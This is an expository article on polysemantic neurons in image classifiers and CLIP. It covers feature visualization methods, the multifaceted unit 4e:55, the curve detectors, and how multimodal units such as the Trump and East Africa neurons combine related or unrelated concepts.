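# Polysemantic neurons in vision models and the limits of reading one feature from each unit's visualization

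## Units, features and the practice of reading one picture per unit

A polysemantic neuron is a unit of an artificial neural network that responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers have found such units in image classifiers, networks trained on both images and text, and language models. In vision models, they complicate feature visualization, which generates an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. Researchers have often taken that image to show the one thing the unit detects. For a polysemantic unit, the image may show a strange mixture of the things it responds to, or only one of them.

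### Layers, units and activation space

An image classifier takes in an image as a grid of numbers and passes it through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous list. Each entry in a list is a unit, or neuron, and its value for a given image is its activation. The network computes that value by multiplying each activation in the previous layer by a weight, adding up the products and applying an activation function to the sum, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

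*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with incoming activations of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit with the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 has an activation of 0.666. A unit with the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a weighted sum of about −3.02, so ReLU sets it to zero. In a real network, training sets the weights and nobody decides beforehand what each unit should respond to, so researchers need a way to find out.

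In a convolutional network, long the standard design for vision, a unit's weights cover only a small window, and the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. This produces a map of activations called a channel. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* reports that InceptionV1, a Google classifier also known as GoogLeNet, evaluates each unit hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. Some researchers reserve "neuron" for one position in the map, but "unit" usually means the whole channel, and a label such as 4e:55 gives the unit's layer and number.

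Ranking images by how strongly they activate a channel requires choosing how to treat activations at different positions. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) averages the activation over all patches of an image, while *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the concepts in polysemantic units, ranks each position on its own. A small object that strongly activates a channel at one position can rank near the top by position but much lower by average.

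The activations of a layer form a vector in activation space, where each unit is one axis. Any other weighted combination of units is a direction in the same space. For example, if two units have activations of 0.67 and 1.57, the direction that weights each by one half has the value 1.12. The activation of unit $i$ on image $x$ is $\langle \phi(x), e_i \rangle$, where $\phi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector and $e_i$ is the unit's axis. Replacing $e_i$ with any vector $v$ gives the value of the direction $v$, so every method that produces a picture or a set of example images for a unit can do the same for a direction.

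### Making a picture of a unit

Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualization holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 as activation maximization, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write the goal as

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \, \bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

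where $a(x)$ is the activation of the chosen unit and $R(x)$ is a penalty on images that look unnatural. The procedure usually starts from random noise. It computes how a small change to each pixel would alter $a(x) - R(x)$, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the total, and repeats. The target can be a unit at one position or a whole channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, mostly used whole channels, which is why many of the pictures from early layers look like tilings of one small motif.

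Without the penalty, the result is usually noise. When Nguyen and colleagues maximized the "bell pepper" output of CaffeNet, an early classifier, without a penalty, they got an image that CaffeNet labelled a bell pepper but no person would recognize as one. The space of possible images is so large that it contains many such patterns. Part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or merge positions, which imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient used to change the pixels. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could not fully explain the effect.

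Remedies differ in how much they assume about natural images. The simplest penalize differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step. Another approach randomly shifts, rotates and rescales the image before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after small movements can accumulate. The pictures in *Feature Visualization* came from 2,560 steps with shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and a change of coordinates that made high frequencies grow more slowly. A stronger remedy searches only images that a separately trained generator network can produce. The objective has changed little. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) still maximizes activation minus a weighted penalty. Its optimizer holds the strength of each spatial frequency constant and adjusts only the phase, which is roughly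 where the pattern at each frequency falls.

These choices affect the picture. A penalty on sharp changes suppresses real edges along with the noise, and a generator can add realistic detail unrelated to the unit. The basic objective also does not require the image to activate only the chosen unit. Nguyen and colleagues note that an image optimized for the "hartebeest" output is likely to activate the "impala" output too, because the two antelopes look alike, so the picture may not show what is unique to its unit.

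The older alternative is to search a collection of real images for those that activate the unit most, commonly the top nine. These dataset examples need no penalty, and they can also cover the middle of the unit's activation range, whereas optimization gives only an extreme. However, real images contain many things. If a unit responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, a reader cannot tell from that photograph alone whether the unit is responding to the bird or the branch. Olah raised this problem in a 2020 talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, for unit 4b:409 of InceptionV1, whose top examples are dogs. The unit might detect dog heads, only snouts, or a kind of fur found on heads. Its optimized picture combined snout, eyes and fur in a head-like arrangement, which favoured the dog-head explanation.

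Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe optimized images and dataset examples as complementary in *Zoom In*. Everything in an optimized image is there because it raised the unit's activation, so the image gives causal evidence. Dataset examples show how the unit responds to real images. They can also reveal a second kind of input missing from the optimized image, but only if the sample is wide enough, because the top nine examples may all be of one kind.

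### Features and facets

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, fur or a car front. Stricter definitions exist, but none is generally accepted. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three and leaned towards defining a feature as any property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the word for a geometric structure in activation space that, when strengthened or suppressed, should change the behaviour tied to the corresponding concept. Much of the visualization literature used the term more loosely. In a footnote to their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues say they use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably, which makes it hard to ask whether a unit has one feature.

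A facet is one of the distinct kinds of image to which a unit responds, and a unit with several facets is multifaceted. The terms come from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016). Its leading example is the output unit for "grocery store", which has to respond both to rows of produce and to a storefront seen from the street. Several facets can belong to one concept, as left-facing and right-facing dog heads do even though their pixel patterns differ. *Zoom In* describes units in InceptionV1 that respond to a dog's head in any pose. The network detects left-facing and right-facing heads along separate pathways, then combines them in units that respond to either.

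Unit 4e:55 in the same network responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and no comparable phrase covers those. It is polysemantic: multifaceted, with unrelated facets. A unit or direction that responds to one feature only is monosemantic. (*Zoom In* calls such a feature "pure".)

Calling a neuron polysemantic requires a judgment that its features are unrelated. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* uses a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, to make this judgment. The model's instructions define a monosemantic neuron as one that responds to one visual feature and a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to multiple unrelated visual features. A unit that responds to two related features fits neither definition, so the model has to either treat them as one broader feature or call them unrelated. The dog-head unit is easy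 to classify as monosemantic, but a unit that responds to wheels and steering wheels would be harder to classify.

Researchers also disagree about how response strength should affect whether a unit counts as polysemantic. *Curve Detectors* uses "polysemantic" only for units with a roughly equal preference for different kinds of stimuli. By that definition, a unit that responds strongly to curves and weakly to something else is still a curve detector.

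### Three assumptions behind one picture

Naming units after their pictures has been widespread and often explicit. In his talk, Olah described the pictures as "variable names" for neurons, easier to remember than 4b:409 and more informative. In the same year OpenAI published Microscope, an online collection of visualizations of every neuron in several widely studied vision models. Its announcement gave, as an example of a typical claim, that unit 4c:447 of InceptionV1 is a car detector built from a wheel detector and a window detector. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) states the general premise that, as a heuristic, one can assume each neuron extracts a certain feature.

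Taking a unit's visualization as a picture of the single feature it detects rests on three separate assumptions:

1. *One feature.* The unit responds to a single feature. Nguyen and colleagues identified this assumption in 2016 as a limitation of the visualization techniques then in use.
2. *A complete picture.* The image shows everything that strongly drives the unit. Optimization gives no such guarantee, since it looks for one high point, and runs from different random starts often end in similar images.
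3. *A single carrier.* The feature belongs to this unit, and not to a combination of units of which this one is merely a part. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that inspecting units one at a time implicitly treats them as a "distinguished basis", a set of axes better suited to extracting meaning than other directions.

Any one of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. A dog-head unit has one feature, but its picture might be incomplete, showing only heads that face left. A picture of 4e:55 that included cat faces, cat legs and car fronts would be complete, but the unit would still have more than one feature. The single-carrier assumption can fail even for a unit that responds only to cars, if the network also represents cars through small contributions from fifty other units. The unit's picture would be accurate,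 but a researcher who switched the unit off to see what the network does without its car feature would remove only a fraction of that feature.

Some of the researchers who used these pictures most also stated their limits. *Feature Visualization* noted in 2017 that neurons are not necessarily the right semantic units for understanding a network. *Zoom In* identified features with directions and said that the useful directions are often, but not always, single neurons. This matters a good deal for tracing how a network computes. If a unit with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations between features, which can't be distinguished from a picture of either unit.

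### Channels, hidden units and the residual stream

The single-carrier assumption is more plausible for some kinds of unit than for others, because "unit" refers to different things in different networks. In InceptionV1 it normally means a channel after a ReLU. The ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so its effect depends on which directions serve as axes. For example, ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns (1, −1). Elhage, Hume and colleagues call axes singled out in this way a privileged basis. They argue that an activation function can encourage features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it, because a network may still place more features in a layer than the layer has units, which they call superposition.

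Several parts of a vision transformer, the type of model that has taken over much of the work of convolutional networks, could be called units. A transformer cuts the image into patches and keeps a vector for each one. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) mostly studied ViT-B16, in which that vector has 768 entries. Each block of the network contains a feed-forward layer, which expands the vector to 3,072 hidden units, applies GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) and projects the result back to 768 entries. When Ghiasi and colleagues visualized the hidden units after the GELU, they got readable pictures of textures, parts and objects. The same procedure gave mostly high-frequency patterns for keys, queries and values, the 768-entry vectors that the attention layers use to compute how patches exchange information.

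Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the network packs too many concepts into 768 entries for any one entry to be clean. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The hidden units are four times as numerous and, unlike keys, queries and values, come straight after an activation function. Either difference could explain the result.

Reading one feature from each unit's picture is hardest to justify in the residual stream, the running sum, kept for each patch or word, to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that layers read from and write to the stream only through matrices. One could rotate the whole stream, and adjust those matrices to match, without changing the network's behaviour, though the coordinates would be entirely different. Because no activation function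 singles out an axis, a coordinate of the stream is not normally called a "neuron" in the usage of *Toy Models of Superposition*, and there is no architectural reason to expect its picture to show one feature.

In language models, where most of the testing has been done, results fit the theory less neatly. Certain residual-stream coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. They ruled out the normalization layers and numerical rounding, and found that a model trained with a different random rotation at every read and write performed just as well, with almost no outliers. They tentatively attributed the outliers to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. *From Attention to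 Activation* (2024) supports this explanation with a version of Adam that does the rescaling in a rotated set of coordinates, which effectively eliminated the outliers.

Outliers show that the axes differ from other directions, but not that they carry readable features. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested for more than outliers in 12 language models by matching single coordinates of one model to single coordinates of another, then repeating the matching after a random rotation. The average correlation between matched coordinates fell from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop was small, but it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, and coordinates also matched linguistic features better before rotation than after. The original axes still did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find, so even where single coordinates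 carry some meaning, other directions carry it better.

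## What pictures and example images show about units in image classifiers

Between 2015 and 2020, most of the evidence against reading one feature from each unit came from people looking at pictures and example images. The networks were image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

An early case showed that the nine images that activate a unit most strongly can mislead. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) describes a unit, number 151 in the fifth convolutional layer of a classifier, whose top nine images are all human faces but which also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion. A researcher who had looked only at the top nine would have called it a human-face detector. The unit could still have a single feature, since "face" covers all three cases. Another unit responded to flowers, although its top nine images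 contained none and its optimized pictures showed only traces of them.

### Starting from different kinds of image

Because runs from random noise tend to end in similar pictures, Nguyen and colleagues changed the starting point in 2016. To visualize an output unit of CaffeNet, such as "bell pepper", they followed these steps:

1. Pass the roughly 1,300 training images of the class through the network and record, for each, the 4,096 activations of the last hidden layer.
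2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation, and then to two numbers with t-SNE, which places similar images near each other on a plane.
3. Divide the points on the plane into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster, pixel by pixel.
5. Run the usual optimization from each of the ten blurry averages.

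For a hidden unit, which has no class of its own, they used the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most.

Visualizing the "movie theater" unit produced pictures of rows of seats and of the building's facade. Visualizing the "bow tie" unit produced ties on a white background, on people and on cats. Hidden units in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, a unit's facets differed first in pose and colour, then in the number of objects, and finally in the kind of object. The researchers picked these units by hand to show variety. They also fixed the number of clusters at ten, so the method could not determine how many facets a unit has.

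To see why the starting image matters, the researchers blended pairs of photographs from different clusters in varying proportions and started optimization from each blend. The result was usually one facet or the other, not a hybrid, but there were exceptions. For example, starting from a stuffed or sliced pepper produced a whole pepper. The researchers offered several explanations, including that whole peppers are far more common in the training images and that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

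Hidden units in the fully connected layers near the end of the network were harder to explain. The visualization of one unit looked like a turtle wearing goggles. The 15 images that activated it most included turtles, scuba divers, whales and sharks, which suggested that it detected "something underwater". But the wider set of images that activated it also included bells, human faces and trucks. Optimization produced the goggled turtle even when it started from an average of face images or of car images.

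Nguyen and colleagues then tried two methods that highlight the pixels responsible for a unit's activation. One produced images too noisy to read, while the other highlighted the outlines of divers, turtles, bells, heads and wheels. The unit might therefore respond to a mixture of unrelated objects, or to a single round outline, vaguely like a pair of goggles, that most of the images contain at some scale. The experiments did not show which explanation is correct, and the same doubt applies to any unit called polysemantic because no single name covers its images.

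### Why the highest point can hide a facet

A small calculation shows how a facet can disappear from a picture. Suppose a unit's activation is

$$a = 1.0\,c + 0.8\,r$$

where $c$ is the amount of cat in the image and $r$ the amount of car, each between 0 and 1. If the image has room for only one object, then $c + r \le 1$. Filling the available space means setting $r = 1 - c$, which gives $a = 0.8 + 0.2c$. This rises all the way to $c = 1$, so the optimum is a pure cat with an activation of 1.0. A car alone reaches 0.8, or 80% of the maximum, yet the picture contains no trace of a car. A list of top images has the same defect. If the collection holds nine photographs of cats that each score above 0.8, the top nine are all cats.

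If both objects fit, the activation peaks at 1.8 when $c = r = 1$, and the picture is a mixture of cat and car. This reveals the car but creates a new ambiguity, because a unit that responds only to a cat and a car together would produce the same picture.

In this example, a search that started from an image of a car would still end at the cat, because replacing a little car with a little cat always raises the activation. An image that is half car and half cat scores 0.9, more than the car alone. A different starting image reveals a second facet only if mixtures of the two facets score lower than either one alone, so that each has its own peak in activation. The blending experiment suggests that many facets of CaffeNet's output units have separate peaks. The unit with the goggled turtle behaved more like the example, since almost every starting image led to the same result. Finding only one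 kind of picture with this method is therefore weak evidence that a unit has only one facet.

### Optimizing for pictures that differ

*Feature Visualization* introduced an alternative in 2017 that needs no photographs to start from. It optimizes several pictures for the same unit at once and adds a penalty when they resemble each other. To compare two pictures, it uses a summary from research on artistic style transfer, the Gram matrix. If $A_i(x,y)$ is the activation of channel $i$ at position $(x,y)$ in some layer, the matrix has the entries

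$$G_{ij} = \sum_{x,y} A_i(x,y)\,A_j(x,y).$$

An entry is large when channels $i$ and $j$ are strongly active at the same positions. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which channels are active together but not where. Moving a cat from the left of the picture to the right therefore does not count as a difference.

The next step writes each picture's matrix out as one long vector. The diversity term is then the negative sum of the cosine similarities between every picture $a$ and every other picture $b$:

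$$C_{\text{diversity}} = -\sum_a \sum_{b \ne a} \frac{\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\cdot \operatorname{vec}(G_b)}{\|\operatorname{vec}(G_a)\|\,\|\operatorname{vec}(G_b)\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The optimizer maximizes the unit's activation and this term together.

In the cat-and-car example, suppose there are two pictures and the diversity term has a weight of $\lambda$. Two identical cats have a total activation of 2.0 and a penalty of $2\lambda$, because the sum counts the pair in both orders. A cat and a car have a total activation of 1.8, and no penalty if they activate entirely different channels. They then score higher than two cats once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1, so optimization makes the second picture a car.

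The method corrected some readings. Without the diversity term, the picture for unit 4a:143 of InceptionV1 had eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With the term, some pictures had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur seemed a better description. Real images mostly fit this description, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur. For unit 5a:9, the method produced pictures of several types of ball.

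The diversity penalty can also add things that have nothing to do with the unit, because it falls whenever the pictures differ, whether or not the difference affects the unit's activation. In the example, if an irrelevant texture reduced the cosine between two cat pictures to zero without lowering either activation, the pair would score 2.0, higher than the cat and the car. *Feature Visualization* acknowledges such artefacts, including eyes, and notes that the differences can be unnatural. For example, the pictures for 5a:9 did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. A second object in a set of diverse pictures is therefore a hypothesis to check against real images. A later method, faceted visualization, gives the researcher more control by steering the search towards a chosen kind of image.

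### Two descriptions of unit 4e:55

The best-known polysemantic unit in a vision model, 4e:55, comes from *Feature Visualization*. After discussing the ball unit, which represents a mostly coherent idea, the paper turned to units that represent "strange mixtures of ideas". It described 4e:55 as responding to two types of animal faces and to car bodies. The caption to the diverse pictures named cats, foxes and cars.

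In 2020 Olah and colleagues described the same unit as responding to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The earlier description had included foxes but not legs, and "car bodies" rather than just fronts. The two descriptions are compatible, since a fox's face looks much like a cat's and one term may have covered both. But they also show how much a list of facets depends on who is looking at the pictures. The unit's two animal facets are different kinds of face in the first list and parts of one animal in the second. Neither article measured how much of the unit's activation came from each facet, so a reader cannot tell whether the car response is nearly as strong as the cat response or much weaker.

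The unit remains the standard example of polysemanticity. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) uses cat faces and car fronts to explain the concept.

### Whether cats and cars share a property

Unit 4e:55 is polysemantic only if no property common to cats and cars explains its response. Olah and colleagues argued that none does, because the pictures show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts in detail. If the unit responded to a shared property, the optimizer could have produced that property, and the image would not have needed whiskers.

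This argument is reasonable, but the detail in the picture might come from earlier layers. A unit in a late layer receives its input from units that already detect fairly complex things, so the optimizer can raise its activation only by activating those units. Suppose 4e:55 responded to two bright round spots side by side, which both a cat's face and the front of a car have. If it detected those spots using input from units for cat eyes and headlights, the picture would contain cat eyes and headlights, with whiskers and chrome around them.

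The appendix to *Feature Visualization* reports that many units in layer 4e react to multiple concepts, though these are usually visually similar. One unit reacts to both satellite dishes and sombreros, and another to turtle shells and fretted instruments. Unit 4a:406 at first looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. *Curve Detectors* reports that the unit's example images showed the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, and that detecting tilted circles explained all of these responses.

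The cat legs are the strongest evidence against a shared shape in 4e:55. They have no paired spots or face-like layout, so a property shared by the legs, faces and cars would have to be quite abstract. Fur could link the legs to the faces, but not to the cars.

A more direct test is to look for other things that have the property cats and cars might share. AISafety.info's introductory article *What are polysemantic neurons* proposes "sleekness" as a possible common property. If that were right, other sleek things such as snakes and ferrets should activate the unit, and some should appear when many strongly activating images are generated. The article reports that researchers ran experiments like this on similar units and found only cats and cars. The 2017 and 2020 accounts of 4e:55 contain no test with snakes or ferrets, but they do include a varied set of generated images, and foxes appeared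 among them. Testing one candidate property also doesn't rule out the others, including shapes that nobody has thought to name.

Later work suggests looking inside the network for the causes of a unit's responses. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) scored each convolutional kernel (the small grid of weights that connects one channel to another) by how much it mattered to a chosen unit's response, then removed the lowest-scoring kernels and left the rest unchanged. Scoring on many images finds the part of the network that produces the unit's responses in general, while scoring on one kind of image finds a smaller part that produces the response to that kind. They used this method to separate the subcircuits that combine in polysemantic units.

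*DUNE* uses a similar idea. For each position where a unit is strongly active, it records how much each unit in the earlier layer contributed, rescales the records to equal length so that only the pattern matters, and groups them. It infers the number of groups from the data, whereas the 2016 method fixes it at ten.

Such a test could give evidence against the idea that 4e:55 responds to a property shared by cats and cars that the network had already computed. If that property were paired bright spots, the same earlier units should drive the response to both, so the explanation fails if different units do. Separate causes would not be enough to make 4e:55 polysemantic, however, because the dog-head unit's responses also have separate causes. The test can show that a unit has distinct facets, but not whether those facets are related.

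On balance, I favor the polysemantic reading of 4e:55. Three kinds of image activate it, no one has proposed a property that all three share, and the same network has a circuit that spreads a car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. But the case depends on pictures and example images, and on a judgment of what looks unrelated.

### Seven lines of evidence for curve detectors

Researchers have tested the opposite claim, that a unit has only one feature, far more thoroughly for the curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1. This is a family of ten units, each of which responds to curves in a particular orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that they really detect curves:

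1. Pictures optimized for the units show curves. *Curve Detectors* adds that this holds even with the diversity term, which for 4e:55 brought out cars.
2. The real images that activate a unit most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Moderate activations come from flatter, interrupted or slightly rotated curves.
3. Drawn curves also activate the units, across different radii, colours and backgrounds. The best drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on real images. Straight lines and sharp corners had a much weaker effect.
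4. Rotating an image of a curve gradually lowers the activation of one unit and raises that of the next in the family.
5. The incoming weights make sense as a way of detecting a curve. Earlier, smaller curve detectors have positive weights at the positions along the arc where their orientation matches it, and negative weights where they face the opposite way.
6. Later units use the curve detectors to build circles, spirals and three-dimensional curved surfaces.
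7. A circuit with weights set by hand, on the basis of this explanation, behaves much like the original. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the two on drawn curves and found that the artificial units approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

Any one of these arguments can fail while the others hold. Many of the images that most strongly activate unit 3b:379 are of clocks, so example images alone could have suggested that it detects clocks. To check, the researchers took one of these images and multiplied the activations of the preceding layer by the unit's incoming weights, which gives each earlier unit's contribution. A picture of the combined contributions showed the curved parts of the image. Drawn curves activate the unit with no clock present, which separately rules out the clock explanation.

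Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 real images into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images without seeing how strongly each had activated 3b:379. The images came in equal numbers from successive bands covering the unit's whole range of activation. At high activations, nearly all the images were curves. But the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and usually weakly, so simply counting the times it fires would make curves look like a small part of what it does.

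*Curve Detectors* therefore weighted each activation by its size, as a rough measure of how much it affects later layers. By that measure, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the unit's output. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and noisy images. Pictures of the contributions showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as unrelated. However, Cammarata did all the labelling and already expected curves. The remaining 45% could include a weak second response, and Olah and colleagues accept that their arguments do not exclude a rare one.

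The ten curve detectors leave gaps in the range of orientations they cover. The same layer also has "double curve detectors", which respond to curves in two different orientations and help fill those gaps. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, considered these likely cases of several features sharing a unit. If so, even units that detect simple shapes in this well-studied network don't always represent a single feature each.

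The seven arguments aren't specific to curves, so researchers could in principle apply all of them to 4e:55. They could render cars and cats from three-dimensional models, trace the incoming weights for each, and check whether later units use the activation as evidence of a cat, a car or both. The main obstacle is the amount of work, since the team expected the curve family to take a week and it took months. Curves are also easy to draw and only a few layers from the pixels, which is partly why the team chose them.

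### Limits of inspection

The easiest problem to fix is the focus on top activations. Gorton divided the range between zero and the highest observed activation into ten equal intervals and sampled real images at random from each, so that if a unit responds strongly to one thing and moderately to another, the samples would show both. In the cat-and-car example, the cars would appear in the intervals up to 0.8. This takes little more work than making a top-nine list.

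A unit's label can also mislead researchers who move between copies of a network. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) describes unit 233 in layer 5a of InceptionV1 as responding to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps boats. The paper used a PyTorch version of the network and reports that this version differs from the original. Gorton later traced differences in another PyTorch copy to its normalization layers and found that they significantly changed the model's behaviour. Unit 5a:233 in pictures of the original network may therefore behave differently from the unit the paper describes.

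Inspection is least informative about how common polysemantic units are. The appendix to *Feature Visualization* first mentions units with multiple unrelated concepts in layer 4d, and it describes most pictures in 5b, the last layer it covers before the output, as nonsensical collages. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found stranger mixtures in CaffeNet's late hidden layers and cleaner pictures at the output, where training assigns each unit a class. In both accounts, mixtures become more common with depth, but these are impressions from browsing, without counts or a fixed rule for which concepts are unrelated. The units studied closely do not show what a typical unit is like either, because researchers chose 4e:55 for its striking mixture and the curve detectors because they seemed clean.

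## Multimodal neurons in CLIP and whether they hold one concept or several

The units described so far came from networks that learned 1,000 fixed labels. CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI introduced in 2021, learned from captions instead. Some of its units respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. Such a unit has several facets by definition, but it is harder to tell whether it has several features, because the facets are usually related.

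### How CLIP matches images and captions

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which output vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained the two together on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Training raises the cosine similarity between an image's vector and its own caption's vector, and lowers it for other captions.

A user classifies a photograph with CLIP by writing a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each possible class and picking the one whose vector is most similar to the image's. This requires no training on class labels. Captions mention celebrities, places, brands and moods, so training a model to match them with images encourages it to learn many features that ImageNet's labels do not.

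Some versions of CLIP's image encoder are ResNets, a type of convolutional network, and others are vision transformers. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of four ResNet versions. They mainly studied a mid-sized version called RN50-x4, where that layer has about 2,560 channels. For each unit, they generated pictures, collected the images that activated it most, and rendered English words as images to see which activated it most. The encoder receives the words only as pixels, so a unit that responds to the word "spider" depends on a learned ability to recognize writing.

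### Spider-Man, Donald Trump and East Africa

Unit 244 of RN50-x4 responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comics and drawings of him, and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues compared it with unit 483 of InceptionV1, a person detector that responds to faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text. They took the term "multimodal" from neuroscience, where a 2005 study found cells in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

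Even the showcase Spider-Man unit covers more than one subject, because it also responds to real spiders, which are not depictions of the character. Spiders and Spider-Man share a name and much of their imagery, which is presumably why their captions overlap.

The researchers examined which images activate the Donald Trump unit at different strengths. As Cammarata had done for the curve detectors, they sorted images from every band of activation without seeing the values, including negative values before the ReLU. They had to check millions of images to fill the extreme bands. They labelled about 650 images. More than 90% of those with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including photographs, caricatures, effigies and campaign hats.

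In the images sampled by activation, weaker activations came from people close to Trump. The researchers also searched the web for photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone, to keep the setting similar, and compared the typical activation for each person. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated the unit, though less strongly than Trump. This second test helps because sampling by activation shows what a strong response usually means, but not how many pictures of Pence leave the unit inactive.

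At the other end of the range, images of Martin Luther King Jr., rainbow flags and the video game Fortnite produced negative values. These look like opposites of Trump in a loose cultural sense. But the ReLU sets every negative value to zero, so later layers receive the same signal from this unit for a rainbow flag as for an image unrelated to Trump.

The unit that Goh and colleagues call the East Africa neuron was the first they had studied closely whose content differed so clearly between strong and medium activations. Among the more than 400 images they labelled, strong activations came from flags, country names and other national emblems, as well as maps, web domains and the names of phone companies and television networks. Medium activations came mostly from images of people of African descent. Their explanation is that a person's appearance is weak evidence of a region but is present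 in every photograph of people, while a flag is strong evidence but rare. The label may not be quite right, since the word that activates the unit most is "Ghana", the name of a country in West Africa.

A picture of this unit, or a list of its top nine images, would therefore show the less common part of what it does. Goh and colleagues note that the number of images falls roughly exponentially as activation rises. If it halved with every 3 standard deviations, there would be 15 images between 10 and 22 standard deviations for each one above 22. Even with each image weighted by its activation, the medium range would supply almost eight times as much of the unit's output as the strong range. The real ratio could differ a lot, but someone who saw only flags would still underestimate how often the unit responds to ethnicity.

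### One subject, a topic or a mixture

A unit with several facets might represent one subject shown in several media, a topic with a central subject and more weakly associated ones, or several unrelated subjects. Goh and colleagues discuss examples of all three but give no formal test for telling them apart, and the reasons for classifying a unit one way or another differ from case to case.

Colour units are the clearest examples of neurons that hold a single concept. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) made 495,000 images, each showing a colour name written in a second colour on a background of a third, and recorded which units of a ResNet version of CLIP responded. Some responded only to a colour, some to any writing, and some to one colour name whatever the colour of the letters. A smaller group responded to one colour as a word, as the colour of the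 letters and as the background. A yellow background and the word "yellow" both represent the same colour, so counting these responses as one feature requires little judgment. Arias and colleagues found such units in shallower layers than those Goh and colleagues had studied, which fits with colour being a simple property.

The Trump unit is better described as responding to a topic. It responds to things with an obvious link to Trump, such as campaign hats and Mike Pence, and the people who activate it most after Trump himself are his associates. Another such unit responds most strongly to words about mental illness and its treatment, and more weakly to sad faces and images of drugs. Goh and colleagues compare such units to topic features in language models, which respond to groups of words that tend to occur together.

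The gradual decline in strength supports the topic reading because it follows how closely each thing relates to the central subject, though someone has to judge that relatedness. The decline alone does not establish a topic, since a polysemantic unit that responds strongly to cats and weakly to cars would also produce graded activations.

Whether a unit's facets are related can also depend on whether we use the network's associations or those of the person interpreting it. One unit responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the association extended beyond this unit, Goh and colleagues took the layer's activations for an image of each word and subtracted the average over 10,000 words. The resulting vector for "terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with the one for "Muslims", the highest for any word that does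 not contain "terror". Judged by the associations CLIP learned from the internet, the unit has one topic. A reader who rejects the association would say that it joins two, terrorism and a religion with almost two billion followers.

A unit's weak responses to a person's associates may also help represent those associates. CLIP recognizes far more people than it has units for, and Goh and colleagues report that combinations of units represent most of them. The Trump unit contributes to representing Pence. On this reading, its weaker activation for Pence is part of how the network identifies him, and the unit carries part of more than one feature.

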